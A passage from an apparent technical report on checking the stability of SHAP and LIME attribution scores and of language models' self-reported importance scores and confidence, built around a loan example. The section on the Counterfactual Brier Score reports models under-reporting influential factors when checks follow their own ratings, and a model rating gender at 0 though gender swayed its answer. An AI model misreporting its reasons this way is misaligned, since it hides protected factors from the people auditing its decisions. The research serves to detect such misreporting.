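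A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation either. One German applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad credit risk, and two runs on this applicant had no top-three feature in common. The five runs gave these scores:

| Feature | Median score | Lowest to highest | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 3 of 5 |
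| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 1 of 5 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median German applicant, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs. But the bank can't know whether an applicant's top three features are that stable without rerunning the calculation.

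### Changing the background data and sampling settings

Repeated runs agree more often when the background sample is larger. On the Give Me Some Credit data, two runs had different top-three features 49% of the time with 100 background records and 19% of the time with 1,600. Larger samples also take more computing time. With 100 records, one run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or about ten seconds per borrower. At that rate, a bank that wants to explain one refusal can do 20 runs in about three minutes.

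Reruns can also agree because of a poor shortcut. Some users compress the background data into a small set of typical records with k-means clustering. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, this made reruns agree much better. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed from those based on the full background data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for plain random samples. The compressed records define a different average person, so the software consistently estimates a different quantity.

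Choosing different people for the background also changes what the score measures. For a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the distance between the person's value and the background average:

$$\phi = w\,(x - \bar{x})$$

Suppose the debt ratio has a weight of 0.4 and the applicant's ratio is 0.455. If the average ratio among all applicants is 0.30, the SHAP value is 0.062. If the bank compares her only with approved applicants, whose average is 0.25, the SHAP value is 0.082. Both values are correct, but only 0.062 can be described as "compared with the average applicant".

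LIME has no background sample of this kind, but somebody has to decide how it makes the altered copies of the input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested this choice on 250 people from US census records. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it used six features, including age, working hours and occupation. For each person, Burger found the 150 most similar records in the training data and drew 1,500 records from them. LIME's usual procedure then fitted a simple model to the results. This served as the reference, and the other versions changed only the source of the 1,500 records:

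| Source of the 1,500 records | Top feature differs from the reference | Squared disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw from the same 150 records | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampling | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling a column keeps its values but assigns them to the wrong people, so one person's age can end up next to another's working hours. This breaks the relationships between features, much as SHAP does when it treats features as independent.

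Rerunning with a fresh draw gave a baseline rate of changes of 8.0%. Shuffling roughly doubled that rate, to between 16% and 20%. The simple models still matched the random forest about equally well on 50 similar people outside the training data, so you can't tell from a good fit which feature ranking to believe.

The 90% is much larger but harder to interpret. LIME samples using statistics of the whole training set, so its copies differ from the reference in their spread, the population they represent and their combinations of features. Burger concludes that the comparison does not isolate one cause. An automatic check flagged 35.9% of LIME's copies as unusual, compared with 4.2% of the reference records. Only 0.2% of LIME's copies contained impossible values, such as negative ages, so these can hardly be the main reason. The experiment also used only one dataset and one type of model, so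 90% is not a general error rate for LIME.

### Changing how a feature is encoded

Data engineers often round or group a number before it reaches a model. For example, a bank might replace exact ages with age groups and keep no record of the change next to the explanation.

Patel measured how this changes attribution scores. The model, again a random forest trained on the US census records, predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel trained it once on exact ages and then froze it. A program then replaced each age with the midpoint of its age group before the model received it. With three groups of equal width, for instance, every age under about 41 became 29.2. The six versions used three, five or ten groups, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people each time, using three seeds for SHAP and five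 for LIME.

The SHAP score for age moved by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor in all six versions. The LIME score moved beyond its noise floor in only two, both with three age groups. In three of the others, the change was smaller than the difference between two ordinary LIME runs, and in the last it was about equal to that difference.

The ratios look large partly because SHAP's noise floor was only about 0.04 percentage points. The 59-fold change moved the score by 2.2 percentage points, and the 2.4-fold change moved it by less than 0.1. A reader would care about the first but hardly about the second. The typical person's top three features stayed the same in all six versions, so re-encoding would not have changed an explanation that lists only the main factors, though it might have changed one that gives percentages.

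The data change passed the usual check, which is whether the predictions hold up. The yes-or-no prediction changed for at most 5.8% of people, and accuracy barely fell. But 45% to 94% of people, depending on the version, had a SHAP score for age that moved well beyond the noise while their prediction stayed the same.

The result does not show that SHAP is less reliable than LIME. Patel proves that, for Kernel SHAP, explaining the model with the rounding program in front of it is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a rounded age, compared with background people with rounded ages. Part of the movement therefore correctly reflects a slightly different person. Any change in the prediction must also change some feature's SHAP score, while LIME's simple model can absorb it in a constant. LIME's noise floor was also 6.8 times SHAP's in raw units, though the units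 differ, and 5.1 times SHAP's as a share of all contributions.

By default, LIME also sorts the values of each continuous feature into four groups before fitting. Patel turned this off. A bank that compares LIME scores from two systems should check that both use the same setting.

Splitting a feature also changes its score. If an engineer turns occupation into 15 yes-or-no columns, SHAP software may give 15 small scores instead of one larger one, and occupation can drop in the ranking. For a fair comparison, the bank should have the software treat the columns as one feature.

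### Making small changes to the input

The fourth part of the test changes the applicant's data by an amount too small to matter, such as one dollar of income. The random seed stays the same, so that new random draws can't cause a difference in the attribution scores. The test counts only changes to the data that don't affect the prediction.

An attribution score can jump even in a very simple model. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.24 if the debt ratio is above 40% or the income is below $40,000, and 0.10 otherwise. An applicant has a debt ratio of 45% and an income of $39,999. The background is one person with a debt ratio of 30% and an income of $50,000, whose predicted risk is 0.10.

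For this applicant, either feature alone is enough to raise the prediction by 0.14, to 0.24. The calculation assigns the whole increase to the feature it adds first and nothing to the other. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of 0.07.

If the applicant earns one more dollar, her debt ratio still rounds to 45% and her predicted risk is still 0.24. But her income no longer raises the risk, so the debt ratio's SHAP value doubles to 0.14 and income's drops to 0.

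This calculation is exact, so more sampling would not remove the jump, which comes from the threshold in the model. Both sets of scores describe the model correctly. But a sentence like "your debt ratio and your income contributed equally" would be true for $39,999 and false for $40,000, so the bank should not print it without mentioning the threshold.

The bank can make a few dozen such changes, discard those that move the prediction noticeably, and record the range of the scores from the rest. A wide range is a reason to look for a threshold near the applicant's values.

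### Retraining the model

Retraining shows how much a score depends on the particular records the model learned from. The usual technique is the bootstrap, in which a program draws records at random from the training data, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as the original dataset. Some records appear several times and others not at all, so each new dataset contains about 63% of the original records. The program trains a new model on each dataset and computes the applicant's scores.

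Suppose the bank does this and the standard deviation of both the debt ratio's and the missed payments' scores is 0.020. With the same averages and assumptions as before, the chance that missed payments come out ahead is

$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-0.021}{\sqrt{0.020^2 + 0.020^2}}\right) = \Phi(-0.74) \approx 0.23$$

Two retrained models would give different orders about 35% of the time. The 0.020 also includes noise from random draws, unless the bank averages several runs for each model. Variances add, so retraining alone contributes √(0.020² − 0.009²) = 0.018.

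Hwang and colleagues changed the training seed and the explanation seed separately. Retraining generally moved the scores more on the two small datasets, but the random draws in the SHAP calculation moved them more on the two large ones.

The most relevant test for lenders is *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, in which Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models on 30,000 credit card accounts from Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models were about equally good at predicting default. Of the 79 features in the encoded data, the credit limit was the most important in 96 models, and the least important feature was the same in all 100. One feature in the middle of the list had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

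Kendall's W, a single summary figure that equals 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.9775, which does not show this pattern. Lin and Wang conclude that lenders should be careful about citing a highly ranked feature to a refused customer if its rank is unstable. They rank features by scores summed over many accounts, which smooths out individual variation, so one applicant's scores could well move more.

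Small datasets with many features are the hardest case. *RoSHAP*, by Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), starts from a study of leukemia with 72 patients and 7,129 measurements of gene activity. The researchers divided the patients into training and test sets in three ways and trained a model each time. All three models classified their test patients perfectly, but their top three genes differed substantially. A laboratory that followed up one model's top genes could spend money on genes that another random split would have left out.

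The researchers could not tell from real data which genes truly matter, so they also ran a simulation with 600 cases and 1,000 features, of which only ten carried a signal. In a single ordinary run, SHAP gave the strongest of the ten a score of zero, ranked it 669th, and put four of the ten in the top 12. When the researchers retrained the model on 1,000 bootstrap samples and combined the scores, the strongest signal ranked first and eight of the ten ranked in the top 12.

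The zero is probably not typical, because the same feature had a nonzero score in all 1,000 bootstrap runs. Unless the single run differed in some other way, a zero in an ordinary run should be very rare. Even after 1,000 runs, two real signals ranked only 53rd and 85th, which shows that repetition can't recover a signal that the data barely contain.

The combined score, also called RoSHAP, is

$$\text{RoSHAP} = (1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

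where *P*₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total score is zero, *m* is the median of the nonzero totals and *s* is the standard deviation. It favors features with large and steady scores. It is useful for choosing which genes to study, but it isn't a contribution to anybody's prediction, so the bank could not print it in place of the 0.062.

Other types of model behave similarly. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) compared models within one ensemble for predicting patients' risk. Blood pressure readings were the two most important predictors in one model and ranked at the bottom in some of the others. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that neural networks differing only in their random starting values often had markedly different attributions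 for the same input, even when they predicted the same class.

Retraining a large model many times can be too expensive. For decision trees and random forests, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, propose a shortcut that keeps the structure of each tree. Every end point of a tree, or leaf, predicts the share of its training records that had the outcome. Suppose a leaf holds *N* records, of which *n* defaulted, and imagine adding *m* borrowers whose outcomes nobody knows. The leaf's prediction then lies somewhere in the range

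$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

If a leaf holds 60 records with 20 defaults, adding one borrower whose outcome is unknown puts its prediction between 0.328 and 0.344. With 2 defaults among 6 records, the range is 0.286 to 0.429, although the original prediction is 0.333 in both cases. A SHAP value for a tree is a weighted sum of the leaf predictions, so a program can compute the lowest and highest score from these ranges without retraining. This interval is too narrow to cover all retraining variation, because retraining can also change the tree's splits.

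### Switching the explanation method

In the last part of the test, the model and the applicant stay the same and the explanation method changes. In work that first appeared in 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that SHAP, LIME and other methods often give conflicting explanations of the same model prediction. They called this the disagreement problem and found that practitioners resolved it with improvised rules of thumb.

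The standard deviation across reruns should not include differences between methods, because SHAP and LIME scores are different quantities. If SHAP gives the debt ratio a score of 0.062 and LIME gives it 0.031, the difference does not show that either score is wrong, and their average has no clear meaning.

Comparing signs and rankings makes more sense. If SHAP shows that income lowered the applicant's risk and LIME shows that it raised it, the bank has to find the reason before it says anything about income. In the simulation by Xiang and colleagues, LIME ranked the strongest signal second, while the single SHAP run gave it a score of zero. But LIME ranked another real signal 999th out of 1,000, so a second method is useful for flagging a possible error, not for deciding which method is right.

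Agreement between SHAP and LIME is weaker evidence than it looks, because both run the model on artificial combinations of values, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and the model's behavior on these inputs can distort both sets of scores.

### What exact algorithms remove

TreeSHAP is the fast exact method for models made of decision trees, so its results have no sampling error from the feature groups. If the bank also keeps the background fixed, every rerun gives 0.062 and the standard deviation is zero.

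TreeSHAP can give different scores for the same prediction even though each is computed exactly. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes two versions. One fills in missing features from an explicit set of background records, and the other uses training-data statistics stored at the trees' branches. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions give different scores whenever features are correlated, as debt ratio and income are. Scores from the first version also change when new background records are chosen.

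TreeSHAP removes the random draws, but its exactness doesn't help with the other parts of the test. Rounding the debt ratio before it reaches the model still changes the input, and the one-dollar example above was an exact calculation. Exact scores can also change when the model is retrained. Xiang and colleagues used explainers designed for trees on their leukemia models, and Zhu and colleagues report that some individuals' Shapley values are very fragile to small changes in the training data, even when the trees keep their structure.

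### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Whether a source of variation counts as error depends on what the bank is claiming. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, contrast the questions "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". The first is about one model, and the second is about the applicant and the world.

| Source of variation | "Your debt ratio raised our model's estimate by 6.2 points" | "Your debt ratio makes you a riskier borrower" |
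|---|---|---|
| Random draws | Error | Error |
| Background data | Changes the meaning, so name the comparison group | Adds uncertainty |
| Encoding | Changes the input, so explain the input the model received | Adds uncertainty |
| Small input changes | A real property of the model | Adds uncertainty |
| Retraining | Does not matter | Adds uncertainty |
| Explanation method | Changes the meaning, so name the method | Adds uncertainty |

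Some researchers object to treating variation after retraining as instability, because two models that predict about equally well can work differently inside, and good explanations of them should then differ too. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should highlight the differences among models in a Rashomon set, a group of models with similar predictions, so that people can choose between them on grounds other than accuracy. A method that gave every model in the set the same scores would be stable but would not help people choose.

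There is good evidence that models can make the same prediction but have different SHAP values. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared pairs of models 93,510 times on 24 datasets, using only cases in which both models made the same prediction. The rank correlation between the two sets of SHAP values was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. SHAP values agreed much better between models of the same type than between models of different types, such as a tree model and a linear model. In one example, both models rate a defendant as high-risk, but the top feature is prior convictions for the tree model, with a share of 38%, and age for the linear model, with 42%.

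Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap between tree and linear models does not disappear with more data if the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A linear model can't represent an interaction, so it spreads the effect over the separate features. "The same prediction" here means the same yes or no, so the two models can still be different functions with different underlying probabilities.

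The objection is correct for the claim about the model. The bank used one particular model to refuse the applicant, and that model's score of +0.062 is not wrong just because another training run would have produced +0.035. Averaging the scores of 20 retrained models would be a mistake here, because the average would describe a model that nobody used. To support its claim about its own model, the bank needs enough reruns, a stated comparison group and a record of the encoding.

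The objection does not justify the claim about the applicant. If 20 equally accurate models give the debt ratio scores from 0.02 to 0.10, the data do not determine how much her debt ratio matters, and the bank's choice among those models was partly accidental. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that, for neural networks too, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. It cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave scores of opposite sign to the same feature.

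If the applicant spends a year paying off debt because of the 6.2 points and the bank retrains its model in the meantime, it will use the new model to decide on her application. The variation between retrained models is then a reasonable guide to how reliable the advice is, even though each score was correct for its own model.

Scores that stay stable after retraining are still not enough to support a claim about the world, because all the retrained models learn from the same records. If those records leave out everyone the bank refused in the past, every model has the same gap, and the scores can agree closely and still be wrong about those people.

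*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) derives confidence intervals for a feature's average importance in the whole population, based on the true relationship between the features and the outcome instead of one trained model. Their width shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people in the data, and rerunning the software does not narrow them. The intervals are valid only if the estimates of the underlying relationships improve fast enough as the data grow. They cover the debt ratio's average importance among all borrowers, not its importance for one applicant.

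## Checking the importance scores a language model gives for its own answers

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and answers "approve" or "refuse". Computing SHAP values for an answer would require running the model on many altered copies of the application. Asking the model how much each factor mattered takes less computation, and it will reply with numbers.

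Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to return its answer, a brief explanation, and a score for each factor between 0.0 ("not important at all") and 1.0 ("critically important"). The prompt doesn't define the values in between. For the loan applicant, the model might return 0.7 for the debt ratio, 0.5 for missed payments, 0.2 for income and 0.1 for account age.

A language model can give these scores without calculating them. It writes "0.7" the way it writes any other text, by choosing likely next words, and the procedure never tests whether a lower debt ratio would change the answer. The 0.7 may still be accurate, because the computation behind the answer may leave traces that the model can use when it writes the score. Rerunning the prompt won't show whether the score is right, because Zhang and colleagues set their models to pick the most likely word every time, so a rerun should give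 0.7 again either way.

### Where the digits come from

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to rate how much each word in a sentence from a movie review contributed to its verdict on the sentence, from −1 to 1 with three decimals. ChatGPT returned scores like 0.500 and 0.750. The sentences averaged 18.2 words but only 2.72 different scores when ChatGPT rated the words before giving its verdict, and 5.69 when it gave the verdict first.

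The researchers then put example ratings with more decimal places, such as 0.8694, into the prompt. The model's scores became less round, but the extra digits came from the prompt. Each sentence still had only a few different scores, and the model copied some of them from the examples. If the examples gave the word "the" a score of 0.163, the model tended to give "the" 0.163 in the new sentence too.

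That was a 2023 model, and newer evidence comes mostly from a related task, in which models score texts written by other people. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) reports that Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that these scores cluster on a few values away from the ends of the scale. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) compared scales with 3, 5, 11 and 21 points and found that changing the number of points moved the normalized scores by 0.098 on average and put 18.2% of the texts into a different category. If importance scores move as much, asking for 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 could turn the debt ratio's 0.7 into the equivalent of 0.6 or 0.8. The bank can easily test this by asking both ways.

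Asking a model for a number can also change what the number is supposed to measure. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight open models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were, from 0 to 9. They compared the ratings with probes, which estimate such a state from the model's internal activity. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, the probe explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read just after. Both the question and a neutral one about the length of the last reply shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations. These ratings concern moods, so they are only a parallel to importance scores.

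### Replacing one factor at a time

The bank can check the 0.7 by experiment:

1. Run the model on the application and record the answer.
2. Replace the debt ratio with a different one, leave everything else alone, and run the model again in a fresh conversation.
3. Repeat this with *n* different debt ratios and count how often the answer changes.
4. Divide the count by *n* and compare the result with 0.7.

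In symbols, the true influence *D* of a factor and its estimate are

$$D = P\bigl(M(x') \neq M(x)\bigr), \qquad \hat D = \frac{\text{number of changed answers}}{n}$$

where *M(x)* is the model's answer to the original application and *x′* is the application with that factor replaced.

By definition, a factor's influence depends on the list of replacements. Suppose the model refuses this applicant whenever the debt ratio is above 0.36. If the bank draws replacements from all applicants, 70% of whom are below 0.36, the influence is 0.7. If it draws only from approved applicants, 90% of whom are below 0.36, the influence is 0.9. When Zhang and colleagues tried other ways of writing the replacements, the models' overall scores barely changed, but the measured influence of individual factors changed noticeably.

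Replacing one factor at a time also misses the influence of factors that are each enough to produce the same outcome. Suppose a debt ratio above 40% is enough for a refusal, and so is an income below $40,000. An applicant with both will be refused whichever one the bank replaces. The check then gives both factors an influence of 0, although together they decide the outcome. Replacing both at once would reveal this.

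The answers also need to be easy to compare. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that answered a question about ten paragraphs with "Not provided in the text". The answer changed no matter which paragraph they replaced, so they concluded that it depended on all ten. But they compared answers letter by letter, so a reworded "not provided" may have counted as a change. Restricting the model to "approve" or "refuse" avoids this problem.

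### How many replacements a digit needs

Each replacement either changes the answer or doesn't, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{D(1-D)}{n}$$

Zhang and colleagues use three replacements by default, so the measured influence can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the true influence is 0.7, those results come up 3%, 19%, 44% and 34% of the time. Three changes out of three is weak evidence for a high score, because it happens 6% of the time even when the true influence is 0.4.

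For a 95% margin of error *e*, the number of replacements should be about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,D(1-D)}{e^2}$$

At a true influence of 0.7, this gives:

| Replacements | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.28 |
| 30 | ±0.16 |
| 100 | ±0.09 |
| about 320 | ±0.05 |
| about 32,000 | ±0.005 |

Writing 0.7 instead of 0.6 or 0.8 requires a margin of 0.05, and writing 0.70 instead of 0.69 or 0.71 requires a margin of 0.005. With four factors, the bank would have to run the model about 1,300 times per applicant for one decimal and about 129,000 times for two. Anyone who doesn't know *D* should plan for the worst case, 0.5, which needs 384 replacements for one decimal.

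Zhang and colleagues report that estimates from five or more replacements came very close to estimates from ten. But ten replacements still leave a margin of 0.28 here, so this agreement doesn't justify reporting even one decimal place. They argue more modestly for three replacements, saying that a rough check can be enough to keep reports honest.

Sometimes far fewer runs are enough. If a factor has only two possible values, such as owning or renting a home, there is only one replacement to try. If the model also always gives the same answer to the same input, a single run shows the factor's exact influence, which is 0 or 1.

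If the bank can run only 20 replacements and the answer changes in 14, it can report "14 of 20" instead of 0.70 so that readers can see how small the test was.

### The Counterfactual Brier Score

To grade a whole set of importance scores, Zhang and colleagues use the Counterfactual Brier Score. It applies the squared error of the Brier score to each factor:

$$\text{CBS} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(p_j - \hat D_j\bigr)^2$$

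Here *m* is the number of factors and *p* is the reported score. A perfect report gets 1 and the worst possible report gets 0. In their example of a choice between two job candidates, the figures are:

| Factor | Reported | Measured | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, gender and age | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
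| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The squared differences add up to 1.00, so the score is 1 − 1.00/5 = 0.80, even though the model badly overrated one factor and badly underrated another. A model that wrote 0.5 for every factor would always score at least 0.75, because none of its squared differences could exceed 0.25.

Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. These are the average scores:

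| Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.965 |
| Questions about several paragraphs (HotpotQA) | 0.783 |
| Questions that invite social stereotypes (BBQ) | 0.709 |
| Yes-or-no questions with evidence (StrategyQA) | 0.458 |

On the last two benchmarks, the models would have done better on average by writing 0.5 every time. The math score is probably high because changing a number in a math problem usually changes the answer, so a high rating for every number is nearly always right. Results on StrategyQA ranged from 0.306 for Qwen3.7-Max to 0.861 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

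Measurement noise explains only a little of this. The expected squared error for a factor is

$$(p - D)^2 + \frac{D(1-D)}{n}$$

so even a model that correctly reports 0.7 loses 0.07 on average with three replacements. The noise term can't exceed 0.083, while the average loss on StrategyQA is 0.542.

### Why it matters which factors get checked

Zhang and colleagues show that concentrating checks on the factors a model rates as important rewards under-reporting. The approach saves the work of checking every factor, but an honest rating of 0.7 leads to checks, and the model loses some points on each one through noise alone. If it rates a factor 0, that factor is never checked and the model loses no points.

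For example, suppose the true influence is 0.7 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for missed payments. The bank checks one factor per application on average, with three replacements, and penalizes the model by the squared error. The expected penalties are:

| Which factor the bank checks | Honest ratings | Zero for both |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in proportion to the ratings | 0.076 | 0 |
| 10% of checks spread evenly, the rest in proportion | 0.076 | 0.045 |
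| 20% of checks spread evenly, the rest in proportion | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Each factor equally likely | 0.077 | 0.447 |

The remedy is to check every factor at some minimum rate, whatever importance score the model gives it. Zhang and colleagues found that reserving 10% of the checks for this made honest reports better than all-zero reports in almost all of their cases. The loan example needs about 17%, because both influences are in the middle of the range, where checks with three replacements are noisiest. With ten replacements per check, 6% would be enough.

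The first test of the theory used a program to calculate the most profitable report for 4,000 cases. When the checks followed the ratings, the program reported the true value for 63.1% of factors and zero for the other 36.9%. When the checks ignored the ratings, it reported the true value for every factor, and with a 10% minimum it did so for about 98% of factors. When a bonus was added for each factor that a check covered, the program stopped hiding factors and inflated them instead, reporting about 0.39 for factors with no influence.

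The five language models behaved like the program when the prompt listed the expected reward for each possible report. When the prompt only described the checking rule, they chose the honest report much less often, so they did not reliably work out the incentive themselves. The problem therefore matters most when a developer trains a model on its score, because training could teach the model to under-report even if no one spells out the rewards.

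A bank has another reason to check factors with low ratings. In one of the stereotype questions, Helen does badly on the math part of an interview and John does well, and the model has to say who is good at math. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated gender at 0, but its answer changed when the researchers changed the genders. A bank that checked only the highly rated factors would miss a protected characteristic that affected the decision despite a low rating, which is the case it most needs to find.

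### How well explanations match behavior

Most research on faithfulness tests written explanations instead of numerical scores. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured how much the distribution of answers shifts when each factor in a question changes, and how often the explanations mention that factor. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between the two.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on the answers (0.03), and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64). Similarly, on a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, and never cited her mental state on arrival, which had an effect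 of 0.32.

On the stereotype questions, the overall faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5 (90% interval 0.42 to 1.00), 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.28 to 0.91) and 0.56 for GPT-4o (0.24 to 0.86). These scores come from only 30 questions, and the intervals are so wide that the second decimals are meaningless and the ranking could easily be due to chance.

A much larger study, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), reached a more favorable conclusion about large models. The researchers tested 75 models by inserting random words into questions and checking whether the explanation mentioned the words that changed the answer. More accurate models were more faithful on every measure, and so were larger models within each family. The tasks involved common sense, where the sensible-sounding reason is usually the real one. The researchers warn that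 the result may not carry over to cases where a model has a reason to hide something.

Siegel and colleagues also found that a faithfulness score depends heavily on how often the test changes the model's answer. Suppose explanations mention 64% of the inserted words that change the answer and 10% of those that don't. If half of all inserted words change the answer, the correlation between whether a word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it is 0.56. If only 1.4% do, as happened with one model on one dataset, the correlation is 0.20, even though the explanations are just as informative. They therefore propose a measure that doesn't depend on how often the answer changes.

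In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps predict what it will do next. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two characteristics. Other language models saw the first case and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, with and without the explanation. Explanations from all 18 models helped, removing between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors and raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models. This is evidence that models have some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack.

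But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Among the commercial models, larger ones were not clearly better, which suggests the gains from size level off once a model is reasonably capable.

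Results are worse when a model has to report one specific influence. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions together with a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion and at most once in four tries without it. The models had to end each answer by naming the information they had relied on, or "none". Nine of the models credited an influential suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50.

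Fine-tuning four open models on their own answers, with the last line corrected to match the removal test, raised balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. But training on users' suggestions alone made the models worse at crediting other kinds of information, such as a retrieved passage, so a bank can't assume that a model trained on one kind of factor reports well on another.

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), the study closest to the loan example, language models classified financial records, including loans. On average, the direction a model gave for a feature's effect matched the direction from SHAP only slightly more than half the time. If a model's explanation is unreliable about whether income helped or hurt an applicant, there is little reason to trust the number it gives for the size of that effect.

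### Decision weights that researchers could verify

The best evidence that models can report numbers about their own decisions comes from Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional people, each with a different kind of decision. One person, for example, was choosing between condos that differed in ceiling height, floor area and three other attributes. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and the models saw only the choices that followed from these weights.

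The researchers used the models' later choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training that taught them the weights, the same models could only guess, and the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised them for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best result the researchers know of for people is about 0.80.

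A correlation of 0.75 still leaves a lot of room for error in any one number. If actual weights are spread evenly from −100 to 100, their standard deviation is about 58. The best estimate of a weight from a model's report would then have a typical error of

$$58 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.75^2} \approx 38$$

points, and even at the human figure of 0.80 it would be about 35. A report like that can often separate a factor that mattered a great deal from one that hardly mattered. It can't separate 43 from 47, and the bank would need the replacement check before printing either.

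## Checking probabilities and confidence percentages

An explanation can contain three kinds of percentage that look alike. The loan model's 23.7% is a classifier's output. If the bank uses a language model to decide, the percentage may instead be the model's stated confidence or a token probability, which is the probability the model gives to a particular next word, such as "refuse".

| Number | Example | What the bank can check it against |
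|---|---|---|
| Classifier output | 0.237 for default | The share of past borrowers with similar outputs who defaulted |
| Token probability | 0.97 for "refuse" | How often the model writes "refuse" after the same prompt, or how often such answers are right |
| Stated confidence | "I am 95% sure" | The share of right answers among those with the same stated confidence |

To check whether answers are right, the bank first has to define a right answer, which could be the judgment of an experienced loan officer or whether the borrower later defaulted. But a refused applicant has no loan to default on, so the bank can use repayment records to check approvals but not refusals. For the same reason, it can check the 23.7% only on people with similar scores who did get a loan.

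### The calibration check

A calibration check compares past percentages with what then happened:

1. Collect past cases that the model did not see in training and whose outcomes the bank knows.
2. Group cases with similar percentages, such as all loans with a prediction between 0.22 and 0.26.
3. In each group, compare the average prediction with the share of borrowers who defaulted.
4. Count the cases in the group and calculate the margin of error of that share.

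Suppose the bank finds 1,000 loans in this group, with an average prediction of 23.8%, and 262 of the borrowers defaulted. The observed frequency is 26.2% with a 95% margin of 2.7 points, so the true rate is probably between 23.5% and 28.9%. The average prediction is inside that range, so it passes the check, but a prediction of 28% for the same people would also have passed. The check therefore doesn't support the second or third digit of 23.7%.

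To grade all the groups at once, researchers use the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and observed frequencies:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed}_b - \text{stated}_b\bigr|$$

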